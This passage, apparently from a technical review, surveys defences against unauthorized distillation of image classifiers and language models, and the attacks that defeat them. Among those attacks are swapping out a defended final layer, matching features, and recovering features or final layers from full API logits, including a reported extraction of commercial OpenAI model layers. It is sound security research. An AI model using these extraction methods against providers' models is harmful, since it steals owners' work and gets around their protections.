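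Ma and colleagues tested whether an attacker could escape the defence by changing the settings. They varied the student's temperature from 1 to 20, the weight on the teacher's signal from 0.1 to 1, and the share of the training images from 10 to 90 percent. The Nasty Teacher harmed students throughout. Lowering the weight on the teacher's signal reduced the harm, but also how much the student could gain from the teacher. All of these students used the standard loss, however, and an adaptive attacker can use a different one.

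### Listening to the teacher with half the network

Within the year, Kundu, Sun and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for such procedures. They first tried to remove the defence's effect by training one student on the Nasty Teacher and a second student on the first. This failed because the first student also became a bad teacher. A ResNet-18 reached 77.55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained without a teacher, but 72.47 percent with a nasty ResNet-50 as its teacher. A second ResNet-18 that learned from the first student reached only 70.99 percent.

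Their second idea worked better. They attached a small extra classifier partway up the student, used the Nasty Teacher to train only the layers below it, and trained the student's final output on the true labels. With the extra classifier after the first of four blocks, the ResNet-18 student reached 77.19 percent, almost as high as when it was trained without a teacher. The misleading probabilities had little effect on the finished student when they were used to train only its early layers.

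A student that pays so little attention to its teacher gains little from a good one. Kundu and colleagues therefore added a third source of training, in which the student's own final output teaches another extra classifier, placed after the third block. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma_1 \mathcal{L}_{teacher} + \gamma_2 \mathcal{L}_{self} + \gamma_3\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S)$$

where the first term holds the teacher's signal at the shallow classifier, the second the student's lessons to itself, and the third the true labels at the top. They gave all three the same weight and moved the shallow classifier to the end of the second block. After training, the attacker deletes the extra classifiers, so the finished student is no slower than before. They call the result a skeptical student.

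On CIFAR-100, a skeptical MobileNetV2 student reached 66.62 percent accuracy with a nasty ResNet-18 as teacher, while a standard student reached 7.13 percent. But the same network reached 69.24 percent with no teacher, so the attack failed the usual test of theft, which is whether the student does better than it would alone. Some larger students did pass this test. A ResNet-50 with a nasty ResNet-50 as teacher reached 78.65 percent, against 78.04 percent alone. However, networks can also improve by learning from themselves, so part of that gain may not come from the stolen model.

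### Flattening the false peaks

Jandial and colleagues left the student's architecture alone and worked on the teacher's outputs. Their first method, High-Temperature Composition or HTC, raises the temperature much further than usual, to 50 or more. At temperature 50, the nasty logits from the cat example give about 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23. The frog's false peak has almost vanished, but so has the lead of the right answer. HTC restores the lead by mixing in the true label *y*:

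$$p_{net} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p_{nasty}^{\tau}$$

With α at 0.9, the student's target becomes 0.34 for cat, 0.24 for frog and 0.21 each for ship and truck. The gap between frog and the other two wrong classes, ship and truck, falls from 0.31 at temperature 4 to 0.03, while the gap between cat and frog stays about the same. The attacker searches for the temperature, the mixing weight and a further multiplier on the teacher's signal that work best for the student.

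The second method, Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), tries to reconstruct the probabilities that the owner hid. The attacker treats the Nasty Teacher as the first model in a chain and trains a second model to classify correctly while differing from the first as much as possible, using the loss that produced the Nasty Teacher. The attacker then trains a third model to differ from the second, and so on, up to four models in these experiments. Averaging the models' outputs tends to cancel the false peaks particular to each model and keep the similarities they share. On CIFAR-100, the divergence from the undefended ResNet-18 was 14.6 for the Nasty Teacher and 5.8 for the averaged outputs.

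The table gives the results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 with a nasty ResNet-18 as teacher. Each study trained its own networks, so the baselines differ slightly.

| Method | No teacher | Standard distillation | With this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical student | 69.24 | 7.13 | 66.62 |
| HTC | 68.90 | 3.15 | 71.01 |
| SCM | 68.90 | 3.15 | 71.06 |
| Skeptical student with SCM | 68.90 | 3.15 | 71.74 |

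In Jandial and colleagues' tests, the same student reached 72.75 percent with a normal ResNet-18 as teacher, so HTC and SCM each restored a little over half of the gain that the defence was meant to remove. HTC did even better when the attacker had no labels. With HTC, the ShuffleNetV2 student reached 74.17 percent, compared with 64.41 percent under standard distillation and 71.43 percent when trained on the true labels without a teacher.

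SCM shows that an attacker can undo the disguise, but not that doing so is worth the effort. The attacker trains every model in the chain after the first using labelled images. Anyone able to do that can also train an ordinary ResNet-18 and distil from it, which would yield roughly the 72.75 percent above. HTC is the more practical attack because it needs no extra networks.

### More peaks, or a key

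Jandial and colleagues also used the SCM chain for defence, proposing that owners release one of its later models instead of the Nasty Teacher. The later models have more false peaks, which should mislead students more. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-50 as the teacher, a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy fell from 63.16 percent with the Nasty Teacher to 54.00 percent with the later model, and a small convolutional network's fell from 58.93 to 54.26 percent.

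The new teacher was less accurate, at 75.44 percent against 77.4, which could by itself have harmed the students. To check, Jandial and colleagues stopped training a Nasty Teacher early, at a similar accuracy. Its students scored 62.95 and 58.45 percent, so the lower accuracy explains little of the harm.

The extra protection is small, however. The convolutional network scored 58.38 percent on its own, so the new teacher removed a gain of only about half a point. ShuffleNetV2 already did better on its own than with the Nasty Teacher, so lowering its score further adds no protection. Honest customers also lose two points of accuracy. The comparison used only standard distillation, so it doesn't show how well the new teacher would resist HTC.

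Some owners want to let chosen partners distil their model while keeping everyone else out. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Distillation Box*, proposed a Nasty Teacher with a key for this purpose. The key is a random pattern of coloured noise the size of an input image. A partner blends it faintly into each image before sending it:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\kappa$$

where *x* is the image, κ the key and λ a number between 0 and 1. The owner trains the model to give useful soft labels for blended images and disturbed ones for plain images, with the same top answer in both cases. The disturbance comes from a modified version of the self-undermining loss. An outsider without the key therefore faces something close to a Nasty Teacher, and can try the attacks that work on one. A partner who leaks the key ends the protection altogether.

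### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

HTC resembles a much simpler technique that needs no teacher. Label smoothing trains a network on slightly blurred labels. If *u* gives every class the same probability, the target is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,y + \epsilon\,u$$

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy. With four classes and ε = 0.9, which is far stronger smoothing than usual, the target for a cat image is 0.325 for cat and 0.225 for each other class. The HTC target in the example above differs from this by less than 0.02 in every class. Some of the accuracy that HTC appears to extract from the defended model may therefore come from smoothing, which the attacker could have applied without that model. Jandial and colleagues compared their students with networks trained on plain labels, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from smoothing.

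*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) argued that distillation is useful only if it beats training the student with label smoothing, which is simpler and requires no teacher. Yang and Ye used this comparison to define distillability in *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (2024). A model is distillable if some distillation method makes a student more accurate than training it alone with label smoothing would. It is resistant to a particular method if that method fails to do so.

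This is a better standard than a comparison with plain training, because it sets the student against something closer to the best the attacker could do alone. Yang and Ye found that, by this standard, Nasty Teachers resisted the leading distillation methods that existed before their own. Their new method, Markov distillation, made the same teachers fully distillable. It passes the teacher's probabilities through a Markov transform, which redistributes probability among the classes by multiplying the list of probabilities by a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to one. The method also trains the transform, so the attacker learns a correction for the misleading outputs instead of choosing one by hand, as in HTC.

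Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, later repeated the test on six pairs of nasty teacher and student, four on CIFAR-100 and two on Tiny-ImageNet. Markov distillation beat label smoothing in all six, by 0.05 to 1.50 points, but three of the margins were below 0.2, which is within the variation between training runs. HTC beat label smoothing in only one pair, but Ye and colleagues fixed its temperature at 20, whereas Jandial and colleagues had searched for the best setting.

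The same experiments suggest that a Nasty Teacher may be less harmful than earlier results indicated. ShuffleNetV2 reached 72.44 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 by standard distillation from a nasty VGG-16, another image network, and 72.65 percent with label smoothing alone. In earlier tests by Ma and colleagues, the same student's accuracy dropped to between 59 and 65 percent with their nasty teachers. The two sets of tests used different teachers and different temperatures, 4 in the newer tests and 20 in the older ones. Ma and colleagues had also found that higher temperatures increase the harm. Much of the damage may therefore depend on the temperature, which any attacker can change.

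### Making all cats look the same

If an attacker can flatten or correct false peaks, the model's owner might do better to remove the information that a student learns from. Ye and colleagues observe that a student learns from differences between images of the same class. One cat looks a little like a dog and another a little like a frog, and the teacher's probabilities reflect this. If the teacher gave every cat the same probabilities, the student would learn no more from them than from a smoothed label.

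To measure how far a model is from this state, take all the images with label *y* and let *s*<sub>y</sub> be the average of the model's probabilities over them. The spread of the outputs around their average is

$$I_y(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\tau}(x) \,\|\, s_y^{\tau}\right)\right]$$

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the image and the predicted label. It measures how much the prediction reveals about the image to someone who already knows the true class. It is zero when all images of a class receive identical probabilities.

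An attacker can raise the temperature to exaggerate small differences, and can use a different temperature for each class. The owner therefore has to keep the spread small at whichever temperature is worst. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(y, p) + \lambda \sum_y P(y)\,\max_{\tau} I_y(\tau)$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of images with label *y*. For three classes that Ye and colleagues examined in an ordinary ResNet-50, the spread was widest at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4, which includes settings that distillers commonly use. Since a maximum is awkward to train against, they replace it with an average over many sampled temperatures that gives most of the weight to the worst ones.

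They tested the resulting models against seven distillation methods, including HTC and Markov distillation, on eight teacher-student pairs from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. None of the 56 combinations produced a student that beat label smoothing. They also tested seven other defences, including the Nasty Teacher and a teacher trained with label smoothing, and each failed against at least one method on every pair they tried. The new models were also slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 73.31 to 73.69 percent.

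The label-smoothed student beat the best student of a protected model by only 0.03 points in the closest case and by less than 0.3 in the widest. For one pair whose scores overlapped, Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the label-smoothed student won each time. Their choice of benchmark is more troubling. They tried thirteen strengths of label smoothing and report selecting the one with "a classification accuracy exceeding that of all knockoff students", meaning all the distilled ones. Taken literally, this means they chose the benchmark after seeing the results it would be compared with. The test would have been fair if they had simply picked the most accurate setting, and with margins this small, the difference between the two selection methods could decide the outcome.

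Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that their models are undistillable. None of the seven attacks was designed for this defence, and the Nasty Teacher also looked safe until someone designed attacks for it. The definition also assumes that the attacker has the true labels. An attacker without them can still use the model's top answers as labels, and a model that gives every cat nearly the same confident output is very useful for that.

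### Corrupting everything except the top answer

A provider that runs its classifier on its own servers can alter each answer as it goes out, without retraining the model. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted antidistillation sampling, the defence for language models, to image classifiers. The owner keeps a small network as a stand-in for the attacker's student and works out which change to its weights would harm it most. The owner then makes two copies of it, one moved a small step ε in the harmful direction and one moved the same distance the other way. For each incoming image, the server compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each class:

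$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \frac{\log p_{+}(y \mid x) - \log p_{-}(y \mid x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

A positive value means that a student would become worse if it learned to raise its score for class *y* on this image. The server adds λΔ to the model's logits, where λ sets the strength of the defence, and returns the resulting probabilities.

Applied directly, the penalty hurt the provider more than the attacker. On CIFAR-100 at a strength of 0.5, it reduced the student's accuracy by 5.9 points and the accuracy of the provider's own answers by 12.2 points. Ullah and Khojasteh trace the problem to the model's confidence. For most images, the top class leads by so much that a moderate change to the logits does not change the answer, but for 13.4 percent of CIFAR-100 images the lead is less than one unit. The penalty does not adjust for this lead, and at a strength of 0.5 it already changed 26.1 percent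 of the top answers.

Their remedy, ADS-C, calculates for each image how strong the change can be before the top answer flips. If the top class leads class *j* by gap<sub>*j*</sub>, and the penalty closes that gap at a rate of *c*<sub>*j*</sub> per unit of strength, the server uses

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{j:\,c_j > 0} \frac{\mathrm{gap}_j - m}{c_j}$$

limited to the range from zero to the strength that the owner asked for. The small reserve *m*, which they set to 0.05, keeps the top class just ahead. In the cat example, the normal teacher's logit for cat leads frog by 6. If the penalty closes that gap at a rate of 10, the answer would flip at a strength of 0.6, so the server stops at 0.595. Cat stays ahead by 0.05. The top answer never changes, and Ullah and Khojasteh prove this for any input.

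The altered probabilities lowered the students' accuracy by 13.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. To lower it as much, the unmodified method would have had to reduce the provider's own accuracy by 22.2, 27.5 and 32.9 points respectively.

An attacker can avoid all of this by keeping only the top answers and discarding the probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh also tested this, and found that the student trained on the altered probabilities did 17.1 points worse than a label-only student on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points worse on CIFAR-10. Together with the losses above, these figures imply that the label-only student scored about 0.3 points below a student of the undefended service on CIFAR-100 and matched it on CIFAR-10.

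That probably understates the defence's effect somewhat, because the students in these tests trained at temperature 1. When the undefended CIFAR-100 service returned probabilities at temperature 4, its student improved by 4.7 points, and an attacker can apply that temperature without the provider's help. Against such an attacker, ADS-C takes away roughly five points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it still takes away almost nothing, because higher temperatures did not help the student.

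Ullah and Khojasteh say that ADS-C does no harm to honest users, but they count only the top answer. A customer who needs to know how sure the model is may see nearly equal probabilities for cat and frog on an easy photograph. If customers never look at the probabilities, the provider could stop returning them, and an attacker would still get the same labels. Compared with returning only labels, ADS-C mainly adds a way to mislead attackers who don't notice the defence. Ullah and Khojasteh also examine versions that change some top answers, so that an attacker who uses only labels can no longer trust them. These versions harm customers by a predictable amount.

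### Language models

A chatbot's customers read the whole answer, so its provider has nothing like the wrong-class probabilities to corrupt. *DistillGuard*, the 2026 comparison that found rewording useless, covers nine settings of four defences: rewording answers, replacing some with deliberate errors, cutting them short, and removing the reasoning. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both open models from Alibaba. The student was trained on 10,000 answers and then tested on mathematics, programming and conversation.

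Only one of the 27 combinations of setting and test lowered the student's score by more than 7 percent. The table shows each defence at its strongest setting. Mathematics and programming scores are in percent, and conversation scores are on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 |
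| Errors in 30 percent of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 |

The small differences in programming scores mean little, because the test has 164 problems and the gap between 91.5 and 93.9 percent is only four problems. Deliberate errors are a poor defence because they hurt the teacher much more than the student. When 30 percent of the answers contained errors, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by 1.2 points.

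Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect, and it hurt honest users more than the student. The teacher's score in mathematics fell by 65.8 points, from 78.4 to 12.6 percent, while the student lost 36.4 points. Ullah and Khojasteh suggest a useful rule that a defence should reduce the attacker's accuracy more than the provider's, because otherwise the provider might as well offer a worse model. Removing the reasoning fails that test badly. The damage to the teacher is probably unusual, though, because the experiment ran Qwen3-14B with its separate thinking mode switched off, which made the reasoning part of the answer. A company that hides a model's private reasoning still lets the customer see a worked solution.

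*DistillGuard* measures protection by comparing a student of the defended model with a student of the undefended one. This comparison leaves out what the student could do before distillation, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already capable. If the student had little to learn from the teacher, a defence would look useless by this measure. The student trained on bare answers became worse at mathematics than it was before distillation, so an attacker would have kept the original model instead.

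The tests also used only the simplest attacker, which asked each question once and trained on every answer. A more careful attacker could check programs by running them and discard wrong answers, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. On the other hand, the tests only covered copying within one model family, and copying between unrelated models may be harder.

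## Why access to features or weights defeats an output-level defence

Some output-level defences, such as ADS-C and the sampling scheme of Diao and colleagues, run only on the owner's server, so someone who steals the weight file gets an undefended model. With the Nasty Teacher, the owner trains the defence into the weights, so the stolen file includes it. Whether the defence still protects anything then depends on which layers it changed.

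### Features that look normal

Ma and colleagues compared a normal and a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by plotting the 512 features that enter each network's final layer and the logits that leave it. In both networks, the features of the ten classes formed separate groups at similar distances from one another, but the nasty network's logits had shifted heavily. They concluded that their method "mainly modifies the weights in the final fully-connected layer". Jandial and colleagues plotted the features of the later models in their SCM chain, which they had proposed as a stronger defence. Those models also separated the classes about as well as a normal network.

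Both teams used t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008 for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. It first converts the distances between feature vectors into similarities. For images *i* and *j* with features *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub>,

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

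It then places one point for each image and moves the points until similarities computed from their positions match these as closely as possible. The width σ<sub>i</sub> adapts to how crowded the surroundings of image *i* are, so tight and loose groups come out at roughly the same size. The similarities are almost zero beyond the nearest neighbours, so they do little to make the distances between groups accurate.

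A t-SNE plot is therefore good evidence that images of one class are neighbours in feature space, but poor evidence about the distances between classes, which Ma and colleagues read from it. It also shows little about how one cat differs from another or whether cats lie closer to dogs than to trucks, which are the relationships a student learns from.

The claim that matters to an attacker is that the nasty network's features are as useful as a normal network's. "Unchanged features" can't mean that the two networks compute the same numbers, because the owner trains the nasty network separately and that training updates every layer. Even two normal networks usually compute different features if they start from different random weights.

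The model's accuracy is better evidence for part of that claim than the plots are. On CIFAR-100, the nasty ResNet-18 is almost exactly as accurate as the normal one. Its final layer is linear, so it can draw only flat boundaries between classes. The model could not reach this accuracy unless its features already separated the classes about as well as a normal network's do.

A final layer can also produce false peaks from normal features. Suppose there is a direction *u* in feature space such that *u* · *h* is about 1 for photographs of cats and about 0 for everything else. If the owner adds 5*u* to the weights that compute the logit for "frog", that logit rises by about 5 for every cat and barely changes for other images. A space of 512 features is large enough to have such a direction for each of 100 classes. A Nasty Teacher could therefore produce its false peaks entirely in its final layer,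 although its loss does not require this. Training may also have moved the features of cats towards those of frogs.

### Getting around the final layer

An attacker who can read the features can throw away the final layer and fit a new one. For a ResNet-18 with 100 classes, the layer has 512 × 100 + 100 = 51,300 parameters, less than half a percent of the network's roughly 11.2 million. The attacker runs each training image through the network once, stores its features *h*(*x*), and finds the weights *W*′ and *b*′ that minimise

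$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W' h(x) + b')\big)$$

Fitting a new final layer to the model's features is standard logistic regression. The features of all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images fill about 100 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can fit the layer in minutes. The attacker then has a teacher with the original features and a final layer that was not trained to mislead. If the images have no labels, the attacker can use the model's top answers as labels, since the defence keeps them mostly correct.

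Feature matching lets an attacker train a student without using the teacher's misleading output probabilities. The attacker trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features, for example with the hint loss from *FitNets*, and then trains the student's own final layer on labels.

An attacker who has the weights can also build the student by pruning the teacher, which means deleting the channels or layers that matter least. The smaller network that remains already computes similar features, and some distillation from the repaired teacher can then restore much of the accuracy lost in pruning. There is indirect evidence that a student's starting point matters. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), students that learned from untrained networks with random weights developed useful features much more strongly if their own weights started close to the teacher's. Those teachers had learned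 nothing about images, however, so the result doesn't show how much a student gains by starting from a trained one.

The other route is to retrain the whole model briefly on labelled images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For the invented cat photograph, a Nasty Teacher computes logits of 8 for cat, 7 for frog and 0 for ship and truck. At temperature 1, it gives cat a probability of 0.73 and frog 0.27, so the cross-entropy is 0.31, while the normal teacher's is below 0.01. The gradient for each logit is the model's probability minus the true label, so training pushes the frog logit down and the cat logit up about equally. The attacker's loss lacks the reward that the owner used to maintain the false peak at frog.

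The defence by Ye and colleagues, which gives all images of a class nearly the same probabilities, needs a different argument because it removes information from the outputs instead of corrupting it. The features can still contain that information for a new final layer to recover. A 100-class model's probabilities contain only 99 independent numbers, so in a ResNet-18, which has a 512-dimensional feature space, two images of the same class can differ along at least 413 dimensions without any effect on the output. A student trained on the features could learn from those differences.

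Ye and colleagues define "undistillable" only for a teacher whose attacker sees just its outputs, and they tested only attacks on outputs. Their training may also make the features within a class more alike, as they note label smoothing can, but an attacker who finds the last hidden layer uninformative can try an earlier one. As future work, they suggest also regularising the model's internal representation, which would at least act on the features that such an attacker sees.

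### What the experiments have tested

No published study appears to have fitted a new final layer to a Nasty Teacher or trained a student on its features alone. The evidence that these attacks would work is indirect. It consists of how the model computes its answers, its accuracy and, as weaker support, the plots.

Kundu and colleagues ran the closest experiment. In most of their work they assumed that the attacker could not see the teacher's features, but they relaxed this assumption in one test. They distilled CIFAR-10 teachers into a ResNet-18 without any real images, using a second network to generate artificial ones. In one version the student matched only the teacher's outputs, and in the other it also matched attention maps, which show where in the image a hidden layer responds most. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary students in percent.

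| Teacher | What the student matched | Normal teacher | Nasty Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Outputs | 22.08 | 20.95 |
| ResNet-50 | Outputs and attention maps | 90.54 | 80.34 |
| ResNet-34 | Outputs and attention maps | 93.41 | 87.70 |

Access to the attention maps raised the accuracy of the Nasty Teacher's student by 59 points, so the hidden layers held much that an attacker could use. But the defence still lowered the student's accuracy by ten points with one teacher and almost six with the other. Either the nasty training damaged the hidden layers too, or the misleading outputs harmed the student, which was still learning to match them.

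The results for skeptical students, which receive the teacher's outputs at a classifier partway up the network, suggest that those outputs caused at least part of the loss. A skeptical student using attention maps lost only 5.8 points to the defence with a ResNet-50 teacher and 1.8 with a ResNet-34. Matching the full features might work better, because an attention map is a coarse summary of a layer.

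A direct test would be to freeze a nasty ResNet-18, fit a new final layer on CIFAR-100, and distil the result into MobileNetV2. This would be quick, because these networks train in hours. If the defence sits in the final layer, the student should come close to the 73 percent it reached with a normal teacher. If it gets no further than the 69 percent it reached without a teacher, the features have probably lost whatever helps a student. The test should also train a second student from the features alone, and compare both students with label smoothing. It would also help to replace the plots with a measure of how well a linear map predicts the normal network's features from the nasty one's, compared with the fit between two normal networks.

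### Attacks that begin without data

The best evidence that a Nasty Teacher can hinder an attacker who holds the weights comes from Ma and colleagues' tests of two data-free distillation methods. Data-Free Learning (DAFL) trains a generator to produce images that make the teacher respond strongly, while training a student on those images. DeepInversion starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the teacher classifies the image as the class the attacker wants.

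To improve an artificial image, both methods work backwards through the teacher's weights to calculate how its response would change with each pixel. DeepInversion also compares the activity in the hidden layers with averages that the teacher stored during training. Ma and colleagues write that students in this setting see only the teacher's probabilities, but that describes only what the student imitates. The attacks as a whole are at least partly white-box, and the defence weakened them.

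The teacher was a ResNet-34 and the student a ResNet-18. With DAFL, the student's accuracy fell from 92.49 percent with a normal teacher to 86.15 percent with a nasty one on CIFAR-10, and from 71.06 to 65.67 percent on CIFAR-100. DeepInversion recovered recognisable images from the normal teacher, but those it recovered from the nasty one contained distorted noise and features of the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not report training any students on them.

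The defence reduced the copy's accuracy, but only slightly compared with what the attacker gained. Someone with no images and no teacher can only guess, which gives 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Relative to guessing, the defence removed about 8 percent of the attacker's gain on each dataset. This does not usefully protect the owner, since the attacker still made a copy with 86 percent accuracy without using a single photograph. The spoiled images matter more if the owner is mainly worried that an attacker could reconstruct private training data.

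To see whether even this much would survive a new final layer, consider how an attacker improves an image *x* so that the teacher assigns it to class *y*. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CE} = J(x)^{\top}\, W^{\top} (p - y)$$

Here *J*(*x*) records how each feature changes with each pixel, *W* is the final layer's weight matrix, *p* is the list of probabilities, and *y* is the true label, written as a list with a 1 for the wanted class and 0 elsewhere. Replacing the final layer changes *W* and *p* but not *J*(*x*). If the nasty final layer directed the search towards the wrong features, replacing it should make the images recognisable again. If nasty training also changed how the features depend on the pixels, some of the damage would remain.

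Some of the harm comes from the outputs. When Jandial and colleagues added HTC, which only flattens the teacher's probabilities, to DAFL on CIFAR-10, the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy rose from 41.79 to 52.96 percent. They do not report the student's accuracy with a normal teacher, so the share of the damage that HTC repaired is unknown.

An attacker without data also needs to find images for fitting a final layer. Public photographs labelled with the teacher's top answers might work, or the attacker could use the images that DAFL generates and repeat the process as the images improve. A layer of this size needs far fewer images than a whole network. If the Nasty Teacher keeps any effect against someone who holds its weights, it is most likely against an attacker who has no suitable images.

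### A defence in a language model's last layer

The location of the Nasty Teacher's defence has to be inferred, but *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) deliberately places its defence in the final layer of a language model. It trains only that layer, often called the language-model head, and freezes everything below. The aim is to make the model's written reasoning hard for a student to learn from while keeping the final answer correct.

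The owner picks one or more small "proxy" models to stand in for the attacker's student. With *p*<sub>T</sub> for the teacher's probabilities and *p*<sub>P</sub> for a proxy's, the loss for the token at position *t* amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathrm{CE}(y_t, p_T) - \lambda\, m_t\, \mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau} \,\|\, p_P^{\tau})$$

where *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the answer. Apart from this switch, it has the same form as the Nasty Teacher's loss. The main difference is that the model moves away from a likely student and not from a normal copy of itself.

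Training took only 100 steps of 128 examples each. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-1B student fell by 12.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 20.8 points on harder ones. The teacher's accuracy rose by 1.5 and 0.8 points. Defended answers typically contained more expressions of doubt and more redundant checking. The baseline for the students' drops in accuracy is not entirely clear, because Li and colleagues describe the comparison model in one place as a student of the undefended teacher and in another as the student before any distillation.

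They also say that the protection is part of the model itself and safeguards it "even if the model weights are distributed or accessed", and they recommend the method to developers who publish their weights. But they list as an advantage that a provider can switch between the standard head and the defensive one without touching the rest of the model. Anyone with the model file can make the same switch, so the claim that the protection survives release of the weights is hard to believe.

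The attacker would not need to train anything for the models in their experiments. Both teachers are public, so the attacker can download the original head, and putting it back restores the original model exactly because the layers below never changed. A company that applied the method to a private model would keep the original head secret, and the attacker would have to fit a new one.

Removing the defence from the head is a bigger job for a language model than for an image classifier. Qwen3-8B, the other teacher, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and 4,096 features, so its head has some 620 million parameters, about 8 percent of the model. But the attacker can start from the defended head and fine-tune it on ordinary text, including worked solutions from another open model. The defence took 12,800 examples to install, so removing it should not take an enormous number, although nobody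 seems to have measured this. Some language models use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. If the owner of such a model altered only the scoring copy, the file would still contain the original.

Li and colleagues' formal problem statement assumes that the attacker sees only the teacher's outputs, and their theoretical argument concerns students that learn from the teacher's text. Neither covers an attacker who edits the model. They list the extra training required and the difficulty of choosing λ as limitations, but do not mention that an attacker could replace the head.

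The term "white-box" can mislead in this literature. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong protection in a white-box setting, by which it means that the owner knows the student and trains the defence, a learned transformation matrix, against it. On the school mathematics problems, the defence lowered the accuracy of such students by 8.79 percent on average, and that of students the owner had not trained against by 4.52 percent. These results do not measure protection against an attacker who can inspect the teacher.

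### When the outputs give away the features

For many models, complete outputs reveal the features of the last hidden layer even to an attacker who cannot see inside the model, because the logits are a linear function of those features. For example, if a model has two features and three classes, with logits *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, anyone who sees the logits can read off both features.

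In practice the attacker does not know the weights *W*, but can still recover the features up to a linear map. Let *d* be the number of features. The attacker collects the logits for more than *d* different inputs, subtracts their average to remove the constant *b*, and writes the results as the columns of a matrix *Z*. Each column is *W* times a feature vector, so *Z* has rank at most *d*, however many classes there are. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds *d* perpendicular directions that span all the columns. With these directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, every set of centred logits *z* gives

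$$U^{\top} z = (U^{\top} W)\, h = A h$$

where *h* is the centred feature vector and *A* is a fixed *d* × *d* matrix. If the model has at least *d* independent outputs, *A* is invertible and no information about *h* is lost.

Not knowing *A* hardly hinders the attacker, because a final layer fitted on *Ah* can do anything that one fitted on *h* can. In feature matching, the small extra layer that maps the student's features to the teacher's can learn to include *A*.

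How much information leaks depends on the number of outputs. The full probabilities determine the logits up to one constant per input, which removes one dimension.

| Model | Independent outputs | Features | What full probabilities reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 99 | 512 | 99 combinations of features |
| ResNet-34, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 999 | 512 | All features, up to a linear map |
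| Qwen3-8B, about 152,000 tokens | About 152,000 | 4,096 | All features, up to a linear map |

The CIFAR-100 models on which researchers usually test these defences therefore favour the owner. With an ImageNet classifier, a customer who receives all 1,000 probabilities at full precision can discard the final layer without seeing the weights. Rounding the probabilities makes this less exact, and returning only a few can prevent it.

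DOGe fails in the same way if the provider returns full logits. The defence replaces *W* with another matrix but doesn't change the features of any given text, so the calculation above still recovers the original features. The attacker should use text from another source, because the defence has spoiled the reasoning that the defended model writes.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this works on commercial systems. They recovered logits through the APIs and counted the independent directions among them, which gives the number of features. For less than $20, they extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear map, and found that the models had 1,024 and 2,048 features. They also determined the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000.

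After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The attack had depended on combining raised token scores with returned probabilities, and OpenAI stopped customers from doing that. This makes the features much harder for customers to reach.

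## Altering the features an attacker sees

An attacker who reads features from the owner's server sees only what the server sends, so the owner can alter the features before sending them. Whether this helps depends largely on whether honest customers need the unaltered features.

### Amplifying the strongest patterns

*Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation* (Hu, Zheng and Lyu, 2025) presents a defence of this kind for models that sharpen small pictures, brighten dark ones or remove haze and rain. These models return pictures, so there are no wrong-class probabilities to falsify. The method, Adaptive Singular Value Perturbation (ASVP), copies the features after each block of layers, distorts the copy and exposes only that copy to outsiders. The original features go on to the next block, so the restored picture does not change.

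Restoration networks compute features for every position in the picture. A layer with 64 features at each of 64 × 64 positions produces a matrix *X* with 4,096 rows and 64 columns. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

$$X = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

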